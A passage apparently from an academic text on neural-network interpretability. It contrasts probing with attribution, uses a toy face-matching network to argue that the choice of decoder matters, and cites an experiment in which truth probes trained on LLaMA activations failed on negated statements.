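That reply is correct but incomplete, because it applies to attribution as well. The gradients of the cat's logit and the cat's probability are also answers to different questions, and both are true of the same network. Probing differs from attribution in what the analyst chooses. In probing, the analyst chooses a property that the state might represent, so a successful probe for blur is evidence, though not proof, that the state represents blur. The target chosen for an attribution is something the state may affect, and even the full Jacobian is only a list of such effects.

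The choice of *decoder* is harder to defend, since it can change the answer to the same question. In the face task, let x₃ and x₄ be 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown, with all four combinations equally common. A linear probe on x₃ and x₄ can correctly classify at most three of the four combinations as matching or differing, while a nonlinear probe can classify all four. A linear probe on the two hidden units also gets all four right, because the units sum to 0 when the expressions match and 1 when they differ. Whether the inputs already represent sameness in a usable format therefore depends on which probe we allow.

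Baker and colleagues accept that a format is usable only relative to some decoder, just as an encrypted file is readable only by someone with the key. But we can choose the decoder by looking at the system. In this network, the next unit applies a ReLU to a weighted sum, and no such unit could compute from x₃ and x₄ alone whether the expressions match. The network's design is therefore a reason to prefer the linear probe, and to say that sameness first becomes usable in the hidden layer.

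Yetman adds that a failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent, since the network may be able to use information that a small probe misses. A successful probe can also mislead. In one experiment that Yetman discusses, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the activations of the language model LLaMA to separate true statements from false ones. The probes' accuracy ranged from 72.2% to 97.3%, but it fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. This suggests that the probes, though trained to detect truth, had learned some other property that correlated with truth in the training examples.
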